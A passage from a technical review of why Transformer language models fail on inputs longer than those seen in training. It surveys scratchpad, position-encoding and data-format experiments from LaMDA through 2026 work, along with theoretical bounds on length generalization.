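| Input | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | – – – 1 0 1 1 0 1 – |
| Scratchpad | 1 1 0 1 1 0 | – – – 1 1 0 1 1 0 – |

The padding worked as follows:

1. They added enough dummy tokens to give every input the same total length, whatever the number of real bits.
2. They divided the dummy tokens at random between the left and right ends.
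3. They padded the scratchpad in exactly the same way as the input.

In the padded example, the needed bit is always 10 tokens back, as it would be for a 4-bit or an 8-bit string padded to 10 tokens. Short and long strings then use the same bucket of the T5 bias, and the output always ends at the same place. The softmax also covers the same number of tokens in both cases, so longer strings do not disperse attention just by adding tokens.

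Padding improved the results, but the models still had significant trouble with longer strings. Unfamiliar distances and early stopping therefore caused at most part of the problem.

The control does not completely rule out the T5 bias as a cause, because the bias can be imprecise even at distances the model saw in training. The longest test strings had 40 bits, so the padded distance must have been at least 40. If LaMDA kept the standard settings of T5's decoder, all distances from 40 to 45 share one bucket. The bias would then be the same for six neighboring tokens, and the model would have to find the one it needs by some other means, which might not work on longer strings. Anil and colleagues did not test this possibility.

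### Errors at each step

When the input was longer than in fine-tuning, the models made mistakes even in the early entries, where they had plenty of practice. A model that followed the right procedure and only lacked practice on later entries should have gotten the first 20 right before starting to fail.

Anil and colleagues infer that attention was not finding the relevant part of the input. This alone doesn't rule out a problem with position, because in an unpadded 40-bit string the needed bit is 40 tokens away at every step, including the first.

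They then tested whether other tokens were distracting the model. For each entry, they replaced irrelevant tokens with dummy tokens. Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1 0 1 and the model has written 1 1 0 so far. It now needs only the last of those entries, 0, and the fourth bit, 1. The four versions of the experiment were:

| Hidden tokens | What the model sees of the input | What it sees of its scratchpad |
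|---|---|---|
| None | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 |
| Earlier entries | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | – – 0 |
| Other input bits | – – – 1 – – | 1 1 0 |
| Both | – – – 1 – – | – – 0 |

All four versions also used the padding. The models generalized perfectly to longer strings when both kinds of distractors, the other input bits and the earlier entries, were hidden. Hiding the other input bits helped more.

Anil and colleagues identify distractors as the main cause of the failure. The experiment is good evidence that the models failed at picking out the right bit, because with the other bits masked they could combine a bit with the previous parity on strings of every tested length. But masking leaves only one bit visible, so it removes the need to know that bit's position as well as removing the distractors.

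The result doesn't show why the models chose the wrong bit. Zeros and ones look the same wherever they occur, so a model can distinguish the fourth bit from the fifth only by some kind of position information. "Distractors" and "imprecise position information" may therefore partly describe the same failure. The experiment does rule out unfamiliar distances as the only reason the T5 bias failed.

### Worked examples instead of fine-tuning

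For the next experiments, Anil and colleagues turned parity into a story about a coin that starts heads up. The question lists people who either flip the coin or don't, with a number before each sentence, as in "(3) Then Ward flips." The scratchpad gives the coin's state after each person's turn, as in "(3) After Ward flips, coin becomes heads."

Anil and colleagues gave the pretrained LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few solved coin-flip problems, followed by a longer one. After seeing examples with three flips, the model could produce a correct 20-step solution. They describe its accuracy at 20 flips as "highly nontrivial" but give no exact figure. They cite earlier coin-flip experiments from *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which the longest problems had four flips.

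The worked examples did not help without a scratchpad. Anil and colleagues summarize their results for the different combinations roughly as follows:

| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer inputs | Better with larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Worked examples | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning + worked examples | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning + scratchpad | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
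| Worked examples + scratchpad | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| All three | Near-perfect | Near-perfect on some tasks | Yes |

The last row refers to few-shot fine-tuning, in which every training problem comes with worked examples. On coin flips, this made the model clearly better at both familiar and longer problems. Its error rate per step also stayed roughly constant throughout a solution. Errors still added up over long solutions, but the model did not suddenly stop following the procedure, which did happen to models after ordinary fine-tuning with scratchpads.

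Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's accuracy on short coin-flip problems but reduced it on the longest ones.

Few-shot fine-tuning was less successful on variable assignment, where the model generalized about as badly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed because the pretrained model could already extend the coin-flip procedure but had to learn variable assignment during fine-tuning. One caption in the paper appears to contradict this by describing the pretrained model's performance on variable assignment as not poor, but the main text clearly treats it as weak.

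They checked the explanation by rewriting the coin-flip task in an artificial style that the pretrained model handled badly. With this version, few-shot fine-tuning also failed on longer problems. This supports their explanation, although they tried only one such style and left a systematic study for later.

### What this says about position encoding

The same model, with the same T5 position bias, could solve longer coin-flip problems before ordinary fine-tuning and did worse on them afterward. This is the best evidence that position encoding is not the only cause of failures on longer inputs. Fine-tuning on short problems changed the procedure the model used but not how it represents distance.

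The success with 20 flips is also striking because the T5 bias helps little at that length. The question and solution together probably take up about 400 tokens. When the model writes a step, the sentence it needs is usually well over 100 tokens back. T5's standard settings put all distances in that range into one bucket, so the model must find the sentence mainly by its content.

Finding the matching step is much easier in the coin-flip story than in the bit strings. Each flip has its own number, and usually its own name, and the scratchpad repeats both. After writing "(3)", the model can look for the earlier "(3)" without measuring how far back it is. Anil and colleagues found no significant difference when the numbers counted upward instead of downward, but they don't report a version without numbers. The coin-flip and bit-string experiments therefore differ in whether the steps are labeled,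 as well as in whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned.

These experiments also can't show what happens beyond LaMDA's pretraining length. If its context window was 1,024 tokens, as seems likely, even the long coin-flip problems fit within it.

### Making scratchpads work on longer problems

Later researchers got models to solve parity on even longer inputs by changing the scratchpad so that the relevant information is easier to find. Abbe and colleagues used an "inductive scratchpad", which masks all earlier entries except the latest one. It also resets the position numbers, so the model processes the hundredth step like the second. The masking resembles that in the LaMDA experiment, but here it is part of the method and applies to the scratchpad, not the input.

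Abbe and colleagues first showed the need for an inductive scratchpad with a task that involved finding paths in graphs. The graphs were the same size in training and testing, but the test paths had 12 steps instead of 6. An ordinary scratchpad failed and an inductive one succeeded. For parity, they trained small models on up to 30 bits, with random spaces between them, and the models could handle 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed. They put the gain in the earlier LaMDA experiments at roughly 10 bits. Because their method changes both what the model can attend to and how it numbers positions, the improvement doesn't show which change mattered more.

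*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general scratchpad format, the Turing Program. Each line copies the previous one with a small change, much like the tape of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time. To add two numbers, for example, the model repeatedly copies them without their last digits and updates the carry and the result so far.

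The method needs a model that can copy long strings reliably, so Hou and colleagues used a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi. Some attention heads can see only a few of the nearest tokens, and the others see everything without any position information. They trained 150-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 50 digits or 50 data points:

| Task | Longest training problem | Longer test problem | Accuracy |
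|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

The last task counts answers within a small margin of error as correct. The addition results varied considerably between five random seeds, though less than in earlier work. During tests, the models used only about the latest 500 tokens as context, so older lines could not interfere. Hou and colleagues caution that accuracy sometimes drops soon after the training length, and that such long scratchpads may be impractical.

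They also trained models to predict the next step of ten randomly generated Turing machines, and the models succeeded on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. The test covered only single steps, so it doesn't show that a model could run a machine to the end. Their theoretical argument also requires that no sequence of a certain length appear twice in the input. Long strings of zeros and ones repeat short sequences many times, so parity is an awkward case for this method.

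### Better positions, or no need for them

Golowich and colleagues also used the parity scratchpad, but gave each entry the same position number as the bit it depends on. This method, called position coupling, is closely related to the Abacus embeddings for addition. With it, small models solved parity on inputs much longer than those they were trained on.

In other experiments, the model skipped steps, writing a scratchpad entry only after every second, third or fourth bit. All versions were nearly perfect at the lengths seen in training, but those that skipped more steps did worse on longer strings, even though their scratchpads were shorter. The number of tokens each entry depended on mattered most for length generalization.

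In a variable-assignment task, their models had to follow a chain of two to five assignments to find a variable's value. With a scratchpad and position coupling, they did well on inputs up to three times the training length. Removing either one greatly reduced performance. So position information can matter a great deal, even though it was not the sole cause of LaMDA's failure. Coupling gives a bit and its scratchpad entry the same position number, so these models did not have T5's coarse buckets for distant bits.

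Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found a way to avoid looking up individual bits. They trained small models on parity strings of up to 30 bits and tested them on up to 60. An ordinary scratchpad still failed on the longer strings, but one that recorded only changes of state worked.

In this version, the model writes "even", then alternates between "odd" and "even", adding one entry for each 1 in the input. For 1 0 1 1 0 1, it writes "even, odd, even, odd, even". It stops when it has written one more entry than there are 1s, and the last entry is the answer. The model has to compare two counts and look at its latest entry, but it never has to find a bit by its position, such as the fourth bit. LaMDA's counting shortcut failed because the model had to learn separately whether each count was odd or even. Here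 the alternating entries show whether the count is odd or even, so the same ability to count helps on longer strings.

The reported results are somewhat better than a typical training run would give, because Kraus and colleagues selected the three best runs for each format, partly by their accuracy on longer inputs.

For problems where counting is not enough, Kraus and colleagues add a unique label, called a signpost, after each input token. The numbers in the coin-flip story serve much the same purpose, as do the place labels that helped T5 with arithmetic. The researchers prove that, under idealized assumptions about training, a Transformer with a fixed set of tokens is guaranteed to extend its scratchpads only on a limited class of highly parallel problems. With an unlimited supply of signposts and a suitable format, it can learn to run any computation at greater lengths. Real models have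 a limited vocabulary, but their context window is also limited, so a finite set of signposts could cover every position in it.

Signposts also helped in prompts for pretrained models. Kraus and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, five worked examples of two tasks: evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as they change places. Numbering the parts of each problem generally improved accuracy, especially on longer problems.

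In another test, the models read a program that changed its variables several times and had to give the final values without writing any steps. They did much better when comments in the program gave both the old and the new value at each change. LaMDA's scratchpad for programs gave only the new value, so the model had to find a variable's latest mention to know its current value. According to Kraus and colleagues, this is another operation that Transformers have trouble extending to longer inputs.

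Large increases in length are still hard to achieve reliably, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Its experiments avoid the problem by splitting the reasoning into segments and passing a summary from each segment to the next. On Sudoku puzzles, the total amount of reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and testing, but the segments stayed about the same length.

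## How much of the failure comes from the position encoding?

The position encoding can cause most of the failure on one task and none of it on another. With a better encoding, small Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 tokens reversed strings of up to 500 tokens with 95% accuracy. With the same encoding, their accuracy on parity stayed at chance.

The padding control for LaMDA kept the encoding and changed the inputs. Other researchers have instead compared models that differ only in their encoding. Nearly all of these models were small and learned a single task from scratch, so the results are direct evidence about encodings but only indirect evidence about large pretrained models like T5 and LaMDA.

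### Five encodings on ten tasks

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared the T5 bias, ALiBi, RoPE, the sinusoidal absolute encoding and no position encoding (NoPE). They trained decoder-only models with about 107 million parameters, using the same settings for every encoding and three random seeds for each combination of task and encoding.

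The ten tasks included copying and reversing lists of words, addition, sorting, parity and following chains of variable assignments. For most tasks, training problems had lengths of 1 to 20 and test problems had lengths of up to 40, measured in words, digits or another unit that suited the task. For SCAN and a similar dataset of string-editing commands, the researchers used existing splits by length.

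Most models were nearly perfect on familiar lengths, whatever their encoding. On longer problems they differed, and a poster by Kazemnejad and colleagues gives this overall ranking:

| Encoding | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| NoPE | 0.69 |
| T5 bias | 0.55 |
| ALiBi | 0.50 |
| RoPE | 0.33 |
| Absolute | 0.22 |

An encoding gets 1 point on a task for coming first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and its score is the average over the tasks. The score reflects the order of the encodings but not the margins between them, so a win by one percentage point counts as much as a win by fifty.

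RoPE behaved more like the absolute encoding than like the other relative ones. ALiBi did worse than the T5 bias on most tasks, although it had kept perplexity flattest in Press and colleagues' experiments. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that ordinary text depends mostly on recent words, which suits ALiBi's bias toward nearby tokens. To copy a list, however, a model has to attend to tokens that come before everything it has just written.

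The T5 bias came second even though the test was probably harder for it than for Google's T5. A 20-word copying problem and its answer take roughly 50 tokens, so with T5's standard settings, such problems would not train the buckets for larger distances, which T5's pretraining does train.

NoPE can work because the causal mask reveals order. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can see, and only the special token at the start of the text has a value of 1, while all others have 0. At position *t*, the head's output is then 1/*t*, from which later parts of the model can work out *t*. In the next layer, a query of (1, −*t*) and a key of (*i*, 1) have the product

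1 · i + (−t) · 1 = i − t

which is a relative position term. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that parameters with this effect exist, not that training finds them. But when they compared the attention patterns of trained models, NoPE's were most similar to those of the T5 bias.

NoPE does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar positions. If a model has trained only on positions up to 50, the value 1/90 at position 90 is new to it. Neighboring positions also become harder to distinguish later in the input, because 1/10 and 1/11 differ by about 0.009, while 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by only about 0.000001.

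Kazemnejad and colleagues later pretrained three larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens of mostly computer code. The pretraining length was 1,024 tokens. These are the perplexities for the last part of files with 1,750 to 2,000 tokens, depending on how much of the file the model could use:

| Tokens of context | RoPE | ALiBi | NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.44 |
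| 1,200 | 3.10 | 2.49 | 2.40 |
| 1,400 | 249 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| 1,600 | 2,054 | 4.11 | 4.58 |

RoPE was slightly better than the others at the pretraining length but useless 400 tokens beyond it. When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned these models on their short tasks, however, all three encodings did equally well. They attribute this to the pretraining length, which far exceeded the length of any problem. LaMDA's parity strings were also much shorter than its likely pretraining length, so this comparison best matches its situation. It suggests that a different encoding might not have helped LaMDA much, though the researchers describe the experiment as preliminary and it did not include the T5 bias.

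### Training on the positions of longer inputs

If unfamiliar positions cause a failure, making them familiar should fix it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, found a way to do this without training on longer inputs:

1. Choose a maximum position well above the length of any test input. They used 2,048.
2. For a training batch of *n*-token inputs, draw *n* different whole numbers between 1 and 2,048 at random.
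3. Sort the numbers and use them as the positions of the tokens.
4. Draw positions in the same way during testing.

A five-token input might get the positions 17, 402, 403, 1,150 and 1,988. The order is still correct, but the gaps are arbitrary, so the model cannot learn a rule that works only at position 12 or at a distance of 12. The model also trains on distances of up to 2,047 without processing more than 40 tokens at a time.

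Ruoss and colleagues trained encoder-only models on inputs of up to 40 tokens and tested them on 41 to 500. They applied the method to several encodings, and it worked best with the relative encoding of Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019. These are some of the results:

| Task | Guessing | Relative encoding | Same encoding, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 50% | 58.3% | 95.1% |
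| Find the missing symbol in a repeated string | 50% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Write a string twice | 50% | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Add binary numbers | 50% | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50% | 52.2% | 50.1% |
| Parity | 50% | 51.8% | 52.2% |

Accuracy here is the share of output symbols that are right, so guessing gets 50% even when the answer is a long string.

The first two rows show that a relative encoding can itself cause failure. Transformer-XL computes a vector from sines and cosines of each distance, so a distance of 300 produces a vector that a model trained on 40 tokens has never used. The T5 bias reuses a learned number instead, but Ruoss and colleagues did not test it.

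The last two rows show that a model can still fail a task when the positions are familiar. Randomized positions raised average accuracy across all 15 tasks in the study from 51% to 66%, where guessing would get 42%. This closed about 30% of the gap between the original encoding and a perfect score. That 30% is only a rough measure of how much the encoding mattered, because it depends on the choice of tasks, and the models may not have learned some of them even at familiar lengths. The accuracies also come from the best of 30 training runs, so they overstate how well a model usually does.

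The parity result is particularly informative because the answer does not depend on the order of the bits. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a model with no position encoding. Because their models had no causal mask, this one had no information about position at all, yet it scored only 51.9% on parity. Order also does not matter in a task where the model must work out where a series of moves ends on a circle of five places. On that task, the model without an encoding scored 61.9%, compared with 23.0% for the relative encoding and 20% for guessing, so position information can do harm when a task does not need it.

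With randomized positions, the developer must choose a maximum position in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, removed this limit by drawing real numbers from a fixed range of 0 to 1,000. During testing, they spaced the positions evenly over the same range. If the training length is 20 tokens, positions are 50 apart in a 20-token input and 25 apart in a 40-token input. Any number of tokens fits in the range, and training has already included gaps of many sizes.

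The researchers tested models similar to Kazemnejad and colleagues' on several of the same tasks. After training on lists of up to 20 words, a model with random float positions and the sinusoidal encoding copied about 80% of 40-word lists correctly. A NoPE model copied about 20% of 30-word lists correctly.

One variation on this experiment isolates the effect of unfamiliar positions. With RoPE, the method averaged 83.7% accuracy on the longer lists. Shimizu and colleagues then drew the training positions from a bell curve, which concentrates them in the middle of the range, but kept the test positions evenly spaced. Accuracy on these lists fell to zero. When they spaced the test positions to match the bell curve, accuracy recovered to 81.9%. The task and lists were the same each time, so the mismatch in positions was enough to make the model fail.

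The gains were smaller elsewhere. With ALiBi, random floats helped on every task but did no better than NoPE on several. Shimizu and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text and tested them on seven sets of reading and common-sense questions. For questions longer than the training window, average accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, and it fell slightly on three of the sets. They note that performance still declines as inputs get longer, and suggest combining their method with Scalable-Softmax, which counters dispersed attention.

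### Addition and multiplication

The same encoding can succeed on one kind of arithmetic and fail on another. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained encoder-only models from scratch to add numbers of up to five digits. They padded all the numbers to the same length, so longer numbers had more real digits but did not make the input longer. The relative encoding in the table adds a learned vector for each distance to the keys:

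| Digits in test numbers | Absolute encoding | Relative encoding | Relative encoding, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8% | 100% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 99.9% | 74.6% |
| 15 | 0% | 97.2% | 47.3% |
| 20 | 0% | 21.3% | 0.4% |

Addition generalized well from 5 digits to 15, but not to 20. The larger model did worse than the smaller one with this encoding, but better in a variant that reuses one layer several times.

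With the absolute encoding, positions beyond the fifth digit of a number contained only padding during training, so the model could not learn what to do with a digit there. Its training curves suggest that it learned each place in the answer separately, whereas the model with the relative encoding learned most places together, as if by one rule. On addition without carries, models with the absolute encoding usually got the five leftmost digits of longer answers right and the rest wrong.

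The length of the answer also mattered. When the models gave only the last two digits of a sum, the absolute encoding reached 73.3% on 10-digit numbers, up from zero for the whole sum. For the last two digits of a product, it reached 88.1% when one of the numbers had 35 digits. These tasks are easier, because the other digits are irrelevant, but they show that a model with an absolute encoding can work on longer inputs if the output stays the same length.

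With every encoding, including relative positions, the models failed at ordinary multiplication of numbers longer than those in training. After learning to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three, they scored zero on six-digit numbers. Even with a one-digit multiplier, the best model got only 12.2% right at six digits and none at seven.

Adding a few long examples to the training set did help. Jelassi and colleagues call this method priming. With 50 multiplications of 35-digit numbers among 5,000 training examples, the model reached almost 100% accuracy on both 5-digit and 35-digit numbers. Fine-tuning an already trained model on 35-digit numbers took about 1,000 examples, and afterwards the model could no longer multiply 5-digit numbers.

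Priming raises the training length to 35 digits, so it is not length generalization in the strict sense. It also works only for the lengths in the added examples. A model primed with 35-digit numbers did not learn to multiply 20-digit ones, and a model primed with even lengths failed on odd ones. With 500 added examples covering every length from 6 to 35, accuracy exceeded 95% at each length. This is a small amount of data, but the failures at the missing lengths suggest the models had not learned a general procedure for multiplication.

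### Combining an encoding with a data format

The longest sums in this line of work came from changing both the position encoding and how the problem was written. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 25 million parameters on additions of up to 40 digits. Their best run reached over 98% accuracy on 100-digit additions.

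Its position encoding was FIRE, which comes from *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*. Like T5, FIRE adds a number to each attention score, but it computes this number with a small neural network *f*. In its simplest form, the bias between the current token at position *i* and an earlier one at position *j* is

bias(i, j) = f((i − j) / i)

The network's input is the distance as a fraction of the text so far. A token halfway back gives 0.5 whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000, and the fraction always lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by *i* makes small distances hard to distinguish in a long text, so the full version uses logarithms:

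bias(i, j) = f(log(c · (i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(L, i) + 1))

The model learns *c* and the threshold *L*. For positions up to *L*, the denominator is constant, so the bias depends on the actual distance.

On ordinary text, FIRE still worked well on inputs longer than those it was trained on. A 125-million-parameter model trained with FIRE on 2,048-token inputs had a perplexity of about 21 at that length and 21.24 at 8,192 tokens, where the best competing encoding had 23.52. *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* also compared encodings on seven long-document datasets, after fine-tuning on 8,192-token inputs. FIRE had the highest average score, at 25.6 points, compared with 24.1 for the T5 bias, 22.6 for NoPE and 15.1 for ALiBi. NoPE's lead on short synthetic problems thus did not carry over to these documents.

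For addition, Zhou and colleagues combined FIRE with three other changes:

- Randomized positions, as in the experiments by Ruoss and colleagues.
- Reversed digits, so that the model writes the ones digit first.
- Index hints, which are matching labels on digits with the same place value. Before reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.

Without the index hints, none of the encodings allowed the model to add longer numbers, and FIRE and NoPE did poorly even at 40 digits. Models trained on 10-digit numbers often used a digit next to the right one when adding 11-digit numbers, which helps explain the failure. The hints let a model find the matching digit by its label instead of by counting.

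Place labels were not enough for most T5 models on reversed digits, possibly because the models never trained on the labels for places beyond their training length. Zhou and colleagues chose a random run of consecutive labels for each example from an ordered set of 102, so their model trained on all of them.

The encoding mattered even with hints and reversed digits. FIRE's best run was almost perfect at 100 digits, while the best runs of RoPE, NoPE and the logarithmic version of KERPLE got visibly worse beyond 60. This contradicts Kazemnejad and colleagues, who ranked NoPE first but did not test FIRE. A ranking of encodings also holds only for a particular data format. Randomized positions helped FIRE but harmed KERPLE, and random spaces between digits helped KERPLE and RoPE but harmed FIRE and NoPE.

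The result depended heavily on chance. Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting parameters. All ten were perfectly accurate on lengths seen in training, but their accuracy at 100 digits ranged from near zero to near 100%. The order of the training data also made a large difference. A model can therefore have a suitable encoding and format and still learn a procedure that fails on longer numbers.

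Longer training examples helped more than larger models did:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers the model could add |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

A model with 268 million parameters did no better overall than the one with 25 million, and with FIRE it did worse at the longest training lengths. T5's results on addition followed a similar pattern.

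### Which tasks can generalize?

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed the RASP conjecture, which says that a Transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs on a task if a short program in a language called RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L's operations imitate those of a Transformer. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the language has no loops or branches, and researchers knew of no RASP-L programs for addition, parity or copying in their usual formats. Transformers also have trouble extending these tasks to longer inputs.

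The conjecture suggests changing a task's format until a short program can solve it. Index hints came from this idea, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports strong length generalization on both addition and parity with changed formats. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* instead changes the model, adding the loop that RASP-L lacks by running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems.

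Later work replaced RASP-L with a more precisely defined language, C-RASP. Its programs count the earlier tokens that meet some condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare the results with fixed numbers. For example, this program checks whether parentheses balance and are never nested more than four deep:

1. At every point, the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4.
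2. At the end, the two numbers are equal.

C-RASP cannot express parity because it has no operation that tests whether a count is even, and comparisons with a fixed set of numbers cannot replace such a test for strings of every length. This fits the counting shortcut seen in the fine-tuned LaMDA models.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proof about an idealized learner rather than the usual training procedure. This learner generalizes in length on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express. According to Kraus and colleagues, the guarantees apply to NoPE and, with some added operations, to absolute encodings. They do not directly cover the T5 bias.

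The 2025 proof also doesn't establish how long the training inputs must be. For example, the rules "answer yes if there are at least 25 ones" and "always answer no" agree on every string of up to 24 bits, so a learner trained only on those strings can't tell which is right. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a training length long enough to distinguish any two C-RASP programs of a given size, even when the programs correspond to two-layer Transformers. Their proof turns equations into C-RASP programs, so an algorithm for the training length could also decide whether a given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which mathematicians have shown no algorithm can do for all such equations.

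The situation is better for Transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. Yang and colleagues proved that a sufficient training length exists for these and grows exponentially with the size of the program. In the worst case, a learner needs an example that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* derives a similar exponential limit for the number of examples, and still describes C-RASP as the most predictive account available.

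Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined the two quantities. For fixed-precision Transformers without a position encoding, they proved that the error rate on longer strings is at most

constant / (N · a(K))

where *N* is the number of random training strings and *K* is their maximum length. The term *a(K)* is a lower limit on the chance that a string of that length shows all the behavior the model needs to learn. It is zero below a threshold length *C* that depends on the model and the number of different symbols.

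If there are two symbols and *C* is 10, then *a(K)* in the bound is the chance of getting at least 10 heads in *K* coin tosses. For 10 tosses this is 1 in 1,024, and for 20 tosses it is about 59%. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the required number of examples by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again reduces the number by less than half, because most sequences of 20 tosses already contain at least 10 heads.

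Henry and colleagues also found in experiments that, for the same total number of training tokens, training on fewer, longer strings can work much better than training on many short ones. This could help explain why 50 long multiplications helped so much in priming and why the longest training problems helped so much with addition. The theory does not exactly cover the priming and addition experiments, because their models had position encodings and their training data were not random strings of this kind.

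### Separating the causes

The experiments on encodings, together with those on T5 and LaMDA, support four causes of failure on longer inputs. For each one, there is a case in which changing little else made a large difference, and a case that it cannot explain:

| Cause | Evidence for it | What it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen positions | A mismatch in positions alone cut copying accuracy from 84% to zero | Failure on parity by a model with no position information |
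| Too many competing tokens | A lower softmax temperature raised one T5 model's passkey accuracy from 9% to 85% | LaMDA's failure on 30-bit strings with unfamiliar numbers of ones |
| Shortcuts | LaMDA models gave the same answer to nearly all strings with many ones | Failures that a new temperature or new position numbers can repair without retraining |
| Output format | On SCAN, supplying the correct answer length raised accuracy from zero to 53% | Failure on parity, where the answer is a single word |

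These causes overlap, so their shares cannot be added up. Index hints, for example, change the format of a problem, but they help by making a digit's position easier to find. A longer input, such as a 500-token string, can also have both unfamiliar distances and more competing tokens, which is why Ruoss and colleagues list flatter attention as a separate problem that their method does not solve.

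The encoding's contribution also depends on which training length an input exceeds. A 40-word list includes positions that are new to a model trained from scratch on 20-word lists, but not to one pretrained on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

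## Does position encoding still limit the input length of deployed models?

Position encoding still limits input length, but mostly beyond the lengths that developers advertise. Models with the usual position encodings still fail on inputs well past their training length, so developers train them on long sequences and advertise a context window (the most tokens a model accepts) of about that length. Inside the window, the best models find a fact hidden in the input almost every time. Many still get worse at reasoning and at keeping track of changes as the input grows, and position encoding seems to cause only part of this decline.

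### Released models past their training length

After T5 and LaMDA, most developers of large language models settled on RoPE, and some chose ALiBi. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, ran four released models with six or seven billion parameters on long texts without further training. LLaMA had a pretraining length of 2,048 tokens, and Llama 2 had twice that. These are their perplexities on scientific papers:

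| Model | Encoding | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | RoPE | 3.84 | about 10,000 | about 60,000 | about 49,000 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 3.37 | 3.76 | 8,461 | calculation failed |
| GPT-J | RoPE | 3.90 | 1,285 | 1,011 | 278 |
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 5.49 | 248 | 1,122 | 1,601 |

RoPE had already failed in small models, but the result for MPT-7B is surprising because that model uses ALiBi. In Press and colleagues' experiments, ALiBi kept perplexity nearly unchanged at 24 times the training length. In MPT-7B, a much larger model, perplexity rose 45-fold when the input doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

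Han and colleagues identify three causes of failure on long inputs, one of which is unfamiliar distances between tokens. LLaMA's attention scores reached much larger values beyond the training length than within it. They also prove that an encoding of limited complexity can distinguish ever more distances only if its scores grow without limit. The T5 bias avoids this growth by giving all large distances the same value.

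The number of tokens is also unfamiliar. If every attention score lies between −*B* and *B*, the entropy of the weights over *n* tokens is at least

log n − 2B

This follows because the entropy equals the logarithm of the softmax denominator minus the weighted average score. The denominator is at least *n* · exp(−*B*), and the average is at most *B*. Attention must therefore disperse as *n* grows unless the scores grow too, which a lower softmax temperature achieves.

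The remaining cause is hidden position information. Even without an absolute encoding, the vectors of the first few tokens in a text were separate from those of later tokens after LLaMA's first layer, and the models seem to rely on these first tokens. Letting each token attend only to its nearest neighbors should solve the problems of distance and number, but it made the models worse, apparently because it cut off the first tokens.

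The repair in *LM-Infinite* therefore has two rules, and needs no training:

- Each token attends only to the first 10 to 100 tokens of the text and to the most recent *L* tokens, where *L* is the pretraining length.
- The model treats any distance greater than *L* as *L*.

At token 10,000, for example, LLaMA would attend to the first 10 tokens and the latest 2,048, and skip the 7,942 in between. With these rules, all four models had perplexities below 7 at 32,000 tokens. LLaMA's was the lowest at 1.02, which would mean it was nearly certain of every token, so the scores at this length may come from a few unusual documents. A later version of the paper, *Simple On-the-Fly Length Generalization for Large Language Models* (2023), extends the claim of fluent text to 128,000 tokens.

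A model can produce fluent text without the skipped tokens, but other tasks need them. In principle, information from the middle of a document can still get through, because each layer reaches another *L* tokens back. A model with 32 layers and a pretraining length of 2,048 could reach 65,536 tokens this way. In practice, accuracy at finding a hidden passkey fell steadily beyond the training length, whereas the unmodified models failed at once. The repair works much like truncating the input while keeping its opening words.

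### Rescaling positions and training on long documents

To use the middle of a long text, a model has to attend to it directly. Position interpolation makes the distances familiar by squeezing the position numbers into the range used in pretraining. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, gives the rule:

new position = old position × (pretraining length / target length)

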